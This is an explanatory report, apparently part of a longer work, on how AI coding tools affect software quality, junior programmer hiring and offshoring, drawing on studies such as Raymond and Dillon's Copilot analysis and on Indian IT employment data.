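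The programs were single functions, and the chatbot ran on a fairly weak model. A better model would leave fewer errors to find, but an agent that writes thousands of lines gives its user much more to understand. The students who built websites with an agent remembered less than those who used a chatbot. People without programming training would presumably do worse than anyone in the Java experiment, since every participant could read the code.

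There is little evidence that employers can hire cheaper workers with a weak understanding of programming and expect them to learn on the job. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of 1,069 students who learned programming with or without AI and found no significant difference in exam results. On average, AI tools don't seem to stop people from learning, but an employer can't count on them to turn beginners into experts any faster.

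### Flaws that somebody else has to find

A program can do what its builder asked and still be insecure or hard to change. Studies of professional developers conflict on whether AI tools make these problems better or worse. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviews 39 studies up to December 2024 and finds contradictory results on code quality, depending on the setting and on how researchers define quality. Rohde cites security research in which AI-generated code contained serious vulnerabilities. He also describes changes that satisfy the request and pass the nearby tests but break a requirement elsewhere in the system, such as keeping records that auditors need.

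Neither source reports how often software built by non-developers has security flaws or what it costs to maintain, and Anthropic's researchers did not follow programs after the session ended. Employers therefore can't infer from the high success rates of people outside software how many of those programs are safe to rely on. Agents can add security checks without being asked, so there may be fewer flaws than the builder's lack of training would suggest. But someone who has never heard of a particular kind of attack won't ask whether the program resists it.

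How much this matters depends partly on whether the builder can see the mistakes. Suppose the lawyer's script processes 400 contracts and the lawyer checks a random 20 by hand. If the script gets one contract in ten wrong, the sample has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, the chance is only 18%. So the lawyer can catch a script that fails often, even without reading any code, but will probably miss one that fails rarely. Missing rare mistakes is acceptable if the script only decides which contracts to read first, but not if nobody will read the others.

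Checking ordinary cases is even less useful for finding security flaws, because attackers look for unusual cases. For example, a booking page might show customers their own reservation, but also show them a stranger's if they change one digit in the web address. The builder could test it for a week without noticing the flaw, because the page works correctly for everyone who uses it as intended.

Maintenance costs depend on how long people need the program. A script that someone runs once and deletes has none. But once other staff depend on a program, somebody has to update it when the business changes. The experiments on understanding suggest that the person who built it may not know how it works. If that person has left the company, a programmer may have to start with code that nobody there has ever understood.

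Most of these flaws are therefore acceptable in personal scripts, prototypes, one-off analyses and small internal tools, provided the programs work on copies of the data, outsiders can't reach them, and the user can check the results against something known. They are not acceptable in software that handles logins, payments or medical records, or that alters data other people rely on. Many useful programs start in the first group and move into the second, as when a sales team starts putting customers' details into a prototype. The company then needs someone who can judge whether the program is safe, rather than relying on the agent's success message.

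## Which programmers employers stopped hiring

The best study of the question found that large companies hired far fewer junior software engineers after buying GitHub Copilot. The number of experienced engineers they hired did not clearly change, but they chose better-qualified people for those jobs. If AI tools let cheaper workers replace skilled programmers, these companies should instead have hired more beginners, or at least cut them last.

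### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't is misleading, because the buyers had hired faster in the 2021 boom and cut back harder afterwards. Ideally, a researcher would randomly choose which firms got the tool first. Raymond and Dillon found that the way big companies buy software comes close to this.

At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to vet a supplier before developers can install its tool. A manager who wants to buy a product outside the normal schedule has to write a business case, wait in each department's queue and get everyone to a meeting. All 5,414 firms in the sample already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code, and they met GitHub about once a year to review that contract. Buying Copilot was easier at this review because the people who had to approve it were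 already involved.

Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records of December 2022, the month before Copilot went on sale to large organisations. A firm with a review in February got an early chance to buy, while a similar firm with a review in November had to wait or start a separate purchase. The firms had set these dates before the product existed, so they couldn't have chosen them with Copilot in mind. The economists could therefore compare hiring in the same month, under the same interest rates and tax law, at firms that had reached their review and firms that were still waiting.

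A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for review, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff per month. If the review affects hiring only by leading some firms to buy Copilot, about a fifth of the firms account for the whole fall, and the fall at those firms must be about five times as large. In the quarterly data, dividing the fall in hiring by the difference in Copilot adoption gives 0.073 ÷ 0.215 = 0.34 in natural logarithms, or a 29% drop, so a firm that would have hired 55 technical workers in a quarter hired about 39.

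The calculation is wrong if something else happens at review time, such as an annual budget meeting that resets hiring targets. Raymond and Dillon looked at reviews a year earlier, before anyone could buy Copilot, and found no effect on hiring. But that check covers only two quarters after each review, and the real effect took three or four to become clear, so the check could have missed a slow response. A second check is more reassuring, because a general hiring freeze would have hit accountants too, and firms hired as many accountants as before. Firms with early reviews were larger on average, because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest customers early in the calendar year, but adjusting for size and industry barely changed the results.

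### Fewer junior coders

To see which jobs firms cut, Raymond and Dillon first estimated how much coding each one involved. They had an AI model read LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that began between 2018 and 2022, without the titles, and estimate the share of duties that consisted of writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. The *code-intensive roles* were software engineers, with an average of 47%, application developers (36%), data engineers (33%) and quality-assurance engineers, who test software (22%). Coding made up less of the work of infrastructure engineers (19%), cybersecurity engineers (15%), systems engineers (7%) and design engineers (5%).

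| Effect of Copilot on quarterly hiring | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so these estimates alone would prove little. The result for experienced engineers is especially imprecise, since it is compatible with both no change and a fall as large as the one for juniors.

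Comparing junior with experienced hiring in different roles gives better evidence. Four quarters after a review, junior hiring relative to experienced hiring had fallen by about 20% in code-intensive roles compared with other technical roles. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that size (the estimate is almost four times its standard error). A freeze across the whole technical department can't explain it either, because that would have affected both kinds of role. The estimates for individual roles point to less junior hiring in each code-intensive role and more in each of the others. Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot cut the share of junior technical recruits who start in code-intensive roles from 72% to 52%.

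The firms did not push out the programmers they already had. Departures, which include resignations and dismissals, were 2.9% higher a year after the review. That difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Technical job advertisements fell by about 14%, though that estimate is less certain, and vacancies stayed open no longer than before. So the firms seem to have wanted fewer recruits rather than struggled to find them.

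Total technical staff hardly changed. The average firm employed 823 technical workers, and a 7.6% cut in hiring left it with only about 16 fewer after a year. Programmers already working at these firms might have noticed only that fewer new colleagues were joining.

### Higher standards for experienced engineers

Firms also changed whom they chose for experienced software engineering jobs. Three to four quarters after a review, new recruits to these jobs had held their bachelor's degrees for 1.3 years longer, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Before Copilot, the firms' experienced engineers had held their bachelor's degrees for an average of 8.7 years. Firms hired 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of jobs they filled with their own staff did not clearly change. The qualifications of new junior engineers stayed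 the same.

The 1.3 extra years of experience is an average across all firms that had reached a review, but only about a fifth of them had bought Copilot because of the review. If Copilot caused the whole difference, recruits at that fifth must have had more than six extra years of experience, which is hard to believe. The graduation year is also missing for about half of the jobs in the data. The true effect is probably much smaller than the estimate. But even a small rise in qualifications is the opposite of what should happen if Copilot let firms fill skilled jobs with less skilled people.

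The fall in junior hiring is consistent with the experiments in which junior developers gained most from Copilot. When each junior gets more done, a firm needs fewer of them, unless it has enough extra small changes to make or gives them some of the work that senior engineers do now.

Raymond and Dillon suggest two reasons why the cuts fell on juniors. A junior coding job is what Garicano and his co-authors call a weaker bundle, because a firm can easily hand over its small tasks separately. Experienced engineers may also have used Copilot for coding they would once have passed to a junior colleague. The hiring data can't separate these explanations or show whether managers were responding to actual or expected savings.

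### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring in the sample fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm each quarter. By coincidence that is also a 29% fall, but it includes every cause, from interest rates to tax changes. Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's share in three ways:

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the slump |
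|---|---|---|
| Every firm experienced the average effect of reaching a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that bought Copilot because of their review cut hiring | about 3 | 19% |
| Every firm with Copilot cut hiring as much as those firms did | 8.1 | 51% |

The highest figure depends on what happened at firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review. They may have been keener to reorganise, and so cut more. But many of them bought an earlier, weaker version of the tool, and some may have used it to produce more software and kept hiring. All three figures also have wide margins of error, because the estimates behind them do.

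The data end in June 2025, before coding agents were common in large firms, so they reflect the effect of coding assistants. Agents could replace more junior work and begin to replace senior work too. Raymond and Dillon also mention that firms may have expected too much from the early tools and will hire juniors again, especially if they later run short of experienced engineers.

### A widening gap for young workers

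More recent figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month on those payrolls up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divided them into five groups, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

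Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers in the more exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had kept pace with the other group's (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young workers, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

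The 19% covers customer service and many other office jobs besides programming, and the pattern remains when the economists leave out computer occupations altogether. It is therefore weak evidence about programmers specifically. For them, Voss reports figures from the same Stanford research group: employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 19% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of those aged 41 to 49 had grown by 14%. (The two 19% figures match by accident. One is a shortfall relative to other occupations, and the other is a plain fall in numbers.)

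Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer an explanation based on the kind of knowledge a job uses. *Codified knowledge* is what people can write down and teach from textbooks or manuals, such as how to sort a list in Python. *Tacit knowledge* comes from practice, such as an engineer's sense that a harmless-looking change will break the billing system at the end of the month. A language model learns from text, so it should be better at codified knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have. According to the economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), employment has fallen among young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen among experienced people in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

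The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, which could mean either that something else is hurting educated workers or that AI replaces what colleges teach. Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is larger among ADP's customers than in national surveys.

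But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so the end of low rates doesn't explain its recent growth well. The losses are also largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but the payroll data can't show how much.

### How employers rewrote junior jobs

A company can also keep a junior job title but expect more of the person it hires. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses US online job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and treats cutting openings and rewriting jobs as separate responses to AI. It also notes that the economists Iscenko and Millet attribute the decline in entry-level hiring to the wider economy.

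Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, looked for both responses in advertisements for American software developers. They counted a job as junior if it asked for up to three years of experience. In the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, junior advertisements fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. Junior advertisements also fell relative to senior ones in other computing occupations, but the drop in software was a further 11% to 13%. They did not fall relative to senior ones for mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay but do more physical work.

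The average experience employers asked for also rose by about four months, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years in the third quarter of 2023. Nearly all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles.

Westby and colleagues conclude that employers now want juniors with better problem-solving and communication skills, and that knowing how to build AI systems did not protect beginners. Their evidence is uneven. They predicted the junior share of advertisements that mention each skill by extending its trend from the previous year. Interpersonal communication had been disappearing from junior advertisements, so they predicted zero, which makes the actual 21% look like a huge surge. The problem-solving result is more believable but small, at 17% against a predicted 13%.

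Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the shift away from juniors began almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, before large firms could buy the business version of Copilot. Either employers acted on what they expected AI to do, or the slump in technology hiring hurt juniors more than experienced programmers. Employers also tend to ask for more experience when jobs are scarce, because they can get it. Mechanical engineers are a useful comparison, but their industries had not gone through the same boom and slump. Raymond and Dillon's results on qualifications are stronger evidence, because the firms they compared were recruiting from the same slack job market.

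In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to compare more than 280,000 firms across the whole US economy. They counted a firm as having adopted AI if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build the technology into its operations. These adopters made up only 3.7% of the firms but employed 16% of the workers. Starting in early 2023, their junior employment fell relative to other firms, and the difference reached about 9% after six quarters. Their senior employment kept growing as before. Here too, the relative decline came from hiring fewer juniors, and fewer juniors left than before.

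Hosseini and Lichtinger also examined the tasks listed in job advertisements. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior advertisements but not in senior ones. Tasks that had mainly belonged to senior staff did not measurably move into junior jobs. This directly tests whether employers are replacing skilled workers with cheaper beginners, because the beginners would have to take over the skilled workers' tasks.

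Firms that advertise for AI integrators may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at these firms was unusually sensitive to interest rates, which rules out one obvious alternative explanation. They admit the decline began surprisingly early and suspect many firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon. If those firms overestimated AI, the cuts could be temporary. The ADP gap was still widening in June 2026, so there is no sign of a reversal so far.

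### Why Danish records show almost no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reached a very different result in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and earnings. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots employed people for about as many hours as similar workplaces that didn't. The estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%.

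Young Danes' share of jobs fell in several exposed occupations, including software development, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Across the exposed occupations, the share of jobs held by early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that encouraging chatbot use could explain at most 0.14 points of that decline, less than a quarter.

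| Study | Comparison | Data end | Result for junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms past their GitHub review with firms still waiting | June 2025 | About 40% fewer junior software engineers hired at firms that bought Copilot because of the review |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More exposed with less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Employment at ages 22 to 25 is 19% short of keeping pace |
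| Westby and colleagues | Junior with senior developer advertisements | Late 2023 for the main result | About 14% fewer junior advertisements relative to senior ones |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertised for AI integrators with other firms | Early 2025 | Junior employment down about 9% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots with others | December 2024 | No measurable effect |

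Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a cut in hiring reduces employment gradually. A firm with 100 junior engineers might lose 30 each year to departures and promotions and hire 30 to replace them. If it cuts hiring by 40%, it hires 18 people instead of 30 and has 88 juniors after a year. The same cut can therefore appear as a 40% fall in hiring or a 12% fall in junior employment.

That doesn't explain the Danish result, because Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at who was being hired and found no change. One likely reason is that they compared workplaces with more AI to workplaces with less, rather than to workplaces with none. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job. The survey also asked about chatbots in general, whereas Copilot works inside the program where developers write code. Developers were only one of the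 11 occupations studied, and although the separate estimate for them is close to zero, its margin of error is too wide to rule out a real change.

The Danish workplaces also chose whether to encourage chatbots. Raymond and Dillon found that early buyers of Copilot had been growing faster than other firms. If the same was true in Denmark, faster growth could have hidden a fall in junior hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard account for earlier trends, but they had no equivalent of the contract dates.

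Comparisons between firms can miss a drop in hiring that comparisons between occupations would detect. If every software company hires fewer graduates because its managers expect AI to do the work, companies that use AI and companies that don't will cut hiring equally, and comparing them will show no difference. The ADP figures would reflect those cuts, but they would also reflect anything else that hurt the same occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes of this kind as one possible cause of the Danish decline, along with the state of the economy.

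For large companies that employ many programmers, Raymond and Dillon's result deserves the most weight, because it depends least on firms' own choices. The Danish study is a good reason not to assume that every employer with a chatbot has stopped hiring beginners.

### What this means for the cheaper-labour account

These large firms hired fewer junior programmers, their cheapest, and asked more of their experienced ones. If they had been replacing skilled programmers with cheaper ones, they should have hired more juniors relative to seniors and relaxed the requirements for skilled jobs. Language models seem to have made beginners easier to do without, rather than as useful as experts.

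The results only partly support complementarity. If Copilot had made experienced engineers much more valuable, firms should have wanted more of them, but there is no clear sign that they hired more, and they took fewer from outside and became choosier. An experienced engineer with an ordinary CV might find it harder to change jobs, even though engineers as a group have kept theirs. Direct substitution explains the loss of junior coding work well, but there is little sign so far that it has spread to senior staff.

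Defenders of the cheaper-labour account can reply that the cheaper workers are not technical staff, the only group Raymond and Dillon count. If a product manager builds an internal tool that a junior engineer would once have built, the change appears in their data only as a fall in junior hiring. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, cites earlier work in which product, data and business staff use conversational tools for work that only technical staff could do before, while the entry requirements for junior developers rise.

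Evidence from Denmark gives this some support. Workers who used chatbots were more likely than others to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, most clearly into IT support and to some extent into office work, where employers don't insist on formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched also grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may give people access to expertise they lack. But IT support is a different job from software engineering, and people who have just changed jobs may also turn to a chatbot because everything is new to them.

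The reply is a weak explanation of Raymond and Dillon's results. They estimated what happened when a firm bought Copilot, and firms mostly gave Copilot to their technical staff. It completed code for people who were already writing it. A product manager without programming skills would have had little use for it, and usually no licence. Most of the work that juniors no longer did must have gone to the tool or to other engineers, or not been done.

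The reply is stronger for the period since mid-2025. Coding agents write software for people who can't program, and managers, salespeople and lawyers have adopted them quickly. None of these studies tracks who has done junior programmers' former tasks since then. Large, established firms are also a special case. Graduates they turned away may have found work at small companies that could never have afforded an experienced engineer and hired a graduate instead.

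Employers could also hire cheaper workers abroad. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot shifted hiring towards India, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift.

Companies used to give small tools, scripts and simple changes to beginners. If staff outside technical roles are taking over this work, a product manager with an AI agent would be competing with the new graduate, who was already the cheapest programmer in the firm. The senior engineer would still have to review what both of them produced.

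## Whether programming work is moving offshore

*Offshoring* means moving work to a country with lower wages, within the firm or through a contractor. It lets an employer cut costs without hiring beginners, because a developer in Bangalore or Kraków can be as skilled as one in Seattle and cost far less. Programming jobs abroad should increase if large language models lead employers to use cheaper labour, but contractors there should lose work too if the models replace programmers directly.

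### How AI changes the cost of a team abroad

Raymond and Dillon give several reasons why AI could help offshore programmers more than others. Language models make it easier to work across a language barrier. They can also explain a specification or an unfamiliar program to an engineer who, unlike colleagues at headquarters, can't ask its author in person. Because the wage gap is so large, even a modest improvement in working at a distance could make many more jobs worth moving offshore.

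They also see reasons to expect the opposite. Clearly specified work is easier to automate as well as to send abroad, and firms may be more willing to stop hiring far from headquarters, where cuts do less damage to their reputation. *Automation-induced reshoring and potential implications for developing economies* (Nii-Aponsah, Verspagen and Mohnen, 2023) describes a similar effect of automation in general. Automation lowers the cost of producing at home, so low wages elsewhere attract firms less, and some production moves back or on to another cheap country.

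An invented example combines these effects. An American engineer costs $90 an hour and a developer abroad costs $25. The American spends three hours specifying and reviewing each change to a program, and seven hours coding it. The developer abroad needs ten hours for the coding, or 15 hours for the whole job. An AI agent does the coding for $20 per change, but a developer abroad still spends two hours reading the specification and directing the agent.

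| Who does the work | Cost without AI | Cost with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| American engineer does everything | $900 | $290 |
| American specifies and reviews, developer abroad codes | $520 | $250 |
| Team abroad does everything | $375 | $145 |

Without AI, sending the coding abroad saves $380 per change. With an agent it saves only $40, and only if better communication has cut the American's part from three hours to two. If that part still took three hours, the shared arrangement would cost $340, more than keeping the work at home. The saving shrinks because the agent leaves little coding for the cheaper worker to do, even though the wage gap hasn't changed.

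A foreign team that does the whole job still costs half as much as the American if, as the table assumes, an agent cuts the team's time to five hours. AI should therefore hurt contractors who code from other people's specifications and help foreign teams that can decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

American tax and visa rules change these sums slightly. A company must wait fifteen years to deduct a foreign developer's salary in full. At a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, that delay costs about 8.5% of the salary, or some $2,600 a year for a developer who earns $30,000, which is far less than the wage gap.

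Higher visa costs can both discourage and encourage offshoring. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work permit for foreign programmers, when the worker is outside the country. That is about $33,000 a year over a three-year visa. An Indian contractor with one such worker at the client's office and nine in India would pay an extra $3,300 a year per team member, which makes offshoring slightly more expensive. But an American company that wanted to bring an Indian engineer to Seattle can avoid the fee by leaving the job in Bangalore. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that tougher visa policies have pushed Indian contractors to hire more part-time staff in the United States, which has raised their subcontracting costs.

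### A model of global knowledge work

*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models how AI affects trade between a rich region and a poorer one. In the model, a basic AI shrinks the trade in routine work, while a sophisticated AI expands it.

In the model, people have the same amount of time but different amounts of knowledge. Each job they take on contains a problem of unpredictable difficulty. If they don't know enough to solve it and produce something, they can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes up the helper's time. The companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), explains that firms form around this arrangement. The less knowledgeable become *workers*, who try every problem first, and the more knowledgeable become *solvers*, who deal only with the problems workers can't solve.

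Suppose workers can complete 60% of jobs on their own, a solver can complete 90%, and answering a question takes a tenth as long as doing a job. In the time a worker takes to do one job, the solver can answer ten questions. Since workers need help with 40% of jobs, one solver can support 25 workers. Together they complete 22.5 of every 25 jobs, compared with 15 if the workers had nobody to ask.

Before AI, the rich region specialises in solving hard problems and the poorer one in routine work. For example, a software architect in California handles the hard questions from a team of coders in India. AI then turns computing power, all of which is in the rich region, into agents that can each do exactly what a person with a certain level of knowledge can do.

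A *basic* agent knows about as much as a worker did. The best solvers in the rich region now earn more by supporting agents than by supporting people abroad, so the region exports less problem-solving and buys less routine work in return. Workers in the poorer region must get help from less knowledgeable people, and the best of these workers become solvers themselves. IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) adds that if the shift is large enough, the poorer region could start exporting problem-solving.

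A *sophisticated* agent knows as much as a solver did. Problem-solving then becomes plentiful in the rich region, which exports more of it. Human and artificial solvers both need workers to bring them problems, so demand for routine work in the poorer region rises. Workers there also gain from cheap expert help. A programmer who could handle 30% of problems alone might handle 90% with the agent's help. The weaker human solvers lose their role and go back to routine work.

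Routine workers do well in the model, even though a sophisticated agent could also do routine work, because people never run out of jobs to take on. Applying this to programming means assuming that demand for software will absorb whatever people and agents produce, which is one of the main points in dispute. If companies want only a limited amount of software, a better agent could take the offshore programmer's work.

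How AI affects programmers abroad also depends on whether it can work alone. Ide and Talamàs find that an AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs, while one that can also work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. By this reasoning, a routine programmer abroad should gain more from a coding assistant than from a coding agent. Banning independent agents only in the poorer region would do little to protect its programmers, because companies in the rich region could still use the agents, and it would harm the poorer region's experts.

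Today's coding agents fit neither description neatly. Like a basic agent, they do clearly specified work well and often miss requirements that nobody wrote down, but they can also explain a bug that a good engineer couldn't figure out. The model shows that AI can help offshore workers at one level of capability and hurt them at another. Its figures come from simulations, and the published replication code (2025) uses no outside data, so it isn't evidence about which is happening.

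### Hiring in India after firms bought Copilot

The most direct test comes from Raymond and Dillon's comparison of firms that had reached their annual GitHub review with firms still waiting. India is the most common foreign location for these firms' engineers, and about 58% of the firms employed technical staff there in 2021 and 2022. Raymond and Dillon examined technical hiring separately in India and in each firm's home country for the 4,509 firms that had employees in India before Copilot went on sale.

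A year after the review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India (0.060 log points) and about 3% lower at home (0.029 log points). Raymond and Dillon say the estimates give no evidence that hiring shifted towards India and, if anything, suggest that it slowed more there.

The standard error of the Indian estimate is 0.189, three times the size of the estimate. The 95% interval runs from −0.430 to +0.310, or from a 35% fall in hiring to a 36% rise. This makes it unlikely that the average firm doubled its technical hiring in India within a year of its review. But it doesn't rule out a rise or fall of a quarter, and either would be a large change for India's software industry if it spread to every employer.

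The uncertainty about the effect of Copilot itself is even greater than that interval suggests, because only about a fifth of firms bought the tool as a result of their review. If the same was true of firms with staff in India, the range for those buyers runs from an 86% fall to a fourfold increase. The estimate is therefore of practically no use for judging how large Copilot's effect was.

The study also misses outsourcing, because it counts only people on a firm's own payroll. A company that stopped hiring engineers and contracted with an Indian supplier would show a fall in hiring at home and no rise in India. The data also predate the spread of coding agents, which are better than assistants at the kind of work companies hand to contractors.

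*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses data from 41 countries to separate two effects of adopting AI: higher productivity across the whole firm, which raises demand for all its workers, and changes in the tasks left for each type of worker. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at companies adopting AI rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%. This agrees with the American evidence that beginners fare worse. But these figures compare levels of seniority, not locations, so they do not show whether work moved between countries. The averages could be the same whether a company cut juniors in both London and Bangalore or only in London.

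### Jobs in India's IT industry

India's technology workforce is growing slowly. Nasscom, the industry's trade association, put it at 5.67 million in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024, 5.8 million a year later and 5.95 million in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. If AI were moving programming to India on a large scale, or destroying the work that India already does, these figures should show it by now, although they cover the whole industry and not only programmers.

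Revenue in India's tech industry is growing much faster than employment. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates that revenue grew by 6.1% in fiscal 2026 and headcount by 2.3%. If headcount had kept pace with revenue, the industry would have added about 355,000 people instead of 135,000. That difference of 220,000 is hard to attribute to AI, because the gap was almost the same the year before, even though coding agents spread quickly between the two years. Business Standard reports that revenue grew by 5.9% in the earlier year and the industry added 133,000 jobs.

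The biggest contractors have done worse than the industry as a whole. IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* covers the year to March 2026, when Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, laid off nearly 20,000 people. Hiring then recovered, and the top five firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. TCS alone employed 598,056 people at the end of September, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). Over the eighteen months, the five firms gained only about 9,000 people, which is almost no growth for companies of this size.

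AI is one of several reasons for the stagnation. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists pressure on prices and productivity from AI alongside an uncertain economy and geopolitical tension. When a contractor's programmers work faster, clients can demand the same software for less money, so the contractor may lose revenue even if it loses no work. Investors have been more pessimistic than the employment figures would suggest. A sell-off in February 2026 cut the value of Indian IT companies by about $44 billion.

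The mix of jobs is changing more than the total. Neeti Sharma, head of the Indian staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring among people with five to twelve years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing and basic support. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%. Routine work is declining and more demanding work is growing, as the cost example predicts.

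New graduates make up 60% to 65% of the net increase in staff at the top firms, according to the research firm UnearthInsight. TCS expects to hire 25,000 graduates this fiscal year and Infosys 20,000. These firms have always recruited heavily from colleges, and Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, says campus hiring is well below its old level. Hiring graduates while shedding people with ten years' experience therefore does not by itself show that the firms are replacing skilled workers with cheaper ones. Showing that would require evidence that graduates with AI tools had taken over the experienced workers' tasks, and Sharma says AI has reduced the need for those tasks.

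The top five shrank in fiscal 2026 while the industry added 135,000 jobs, so the growth must have come from other employers. One possible source is multinationals' own engineering centres in India, known as *global capability centres*. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted about 1.9 million people at more than 1,700 of them in fiscal 2024. That count is too old to show the effect of agents. It also rises when a company moves work from an Indian contractor to its own Indian centre, even though no job leaves a rich country. Still, these centres are where AI is most likely to help offshoring, because their engineers work on their own company's products and can take over whole systems, while a contractor often gets only the coding.

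### Companies that hire developers across borders

Smaller companies often hire individual developers abroad through platforms such as Deel, which handles contracts and payroll in many countries. Deel's economist Lauren Thomas told LeadDev's *Is "agent-shoring" the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) that the number of software jobs is still growing but that the share going offshore "seems to be falling or remaining constant". American and British companies have become a little less likely to hire ordinary software engineers abroad and a little more likely to hire people who build AI there, though these are still a tiny part of the total. The offshore share would have to rise if companies were to refill the posts they cut with cheaper staff abroad, as some forecasts predict. However, Deel's data cover only its own customers, and it gave no figures for the size of the change.

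In one case from LeadDev's interviews, AI directly replaced a low-cost offshore developer. Patrick Husting, an entrepreneur who had hired offshore developers for fifteen years, now does their work himself with AI tools. When a developer he had worked with for a decade asked about upcoming projects, Husting had to turn him away. The developer replied, "I think I've been replaced by AI."

But some of the software Husting now produces took no work from that developer. He used an agent to move part of his horse-riding app to a new programming framework, a job he would otherwise have put off for years because the app earns too little to pay anyone to do it. Counting everything the agent wrote as lost offshore work would overstate the loss.

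Sam Clemens, who runs a company called Reprise, did the reverse and hired a team in Ukraine and Poland to build the AI foundations of its product. The reason he gave was their experience, not their price. They had already done such a project for other clients, and his American engineers hadn't. An agent doesn't replace a team's expertise, wherever the team is.

### Call centres in the Philippines

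Offshore jobs don't always disappear as soon as AI can do many of their tasks. The Brookings Institution estimated that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks had high potential for automation. Yet Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that employment in Philippine call centres rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to two million.

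Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI helped to cause this. AI makes each call cheaper, so companies serve more customers and open more lines. A 2023 study of more than 5,000 support agents found that an AI assistant raised their productivity by 14%. At that rate, companies need 12% fewer people to handle the same number of calls. The number of calls would have to grow by 14% to keep every job, which the industry could achieve in a couple of good years.

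Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that AI may also contribute by making language less of an obstacle to hiring abroad. After eBay introduced automatic translation, exports through the site rose by 17.5%. If AI has a similar effect on hiring, companies can buy labour from abroad as easily as goods. The growth in Manila could then include jobs that used to be in Ohio, which would make it evidence for AI-assisted offshoring as well as against mass replacement.

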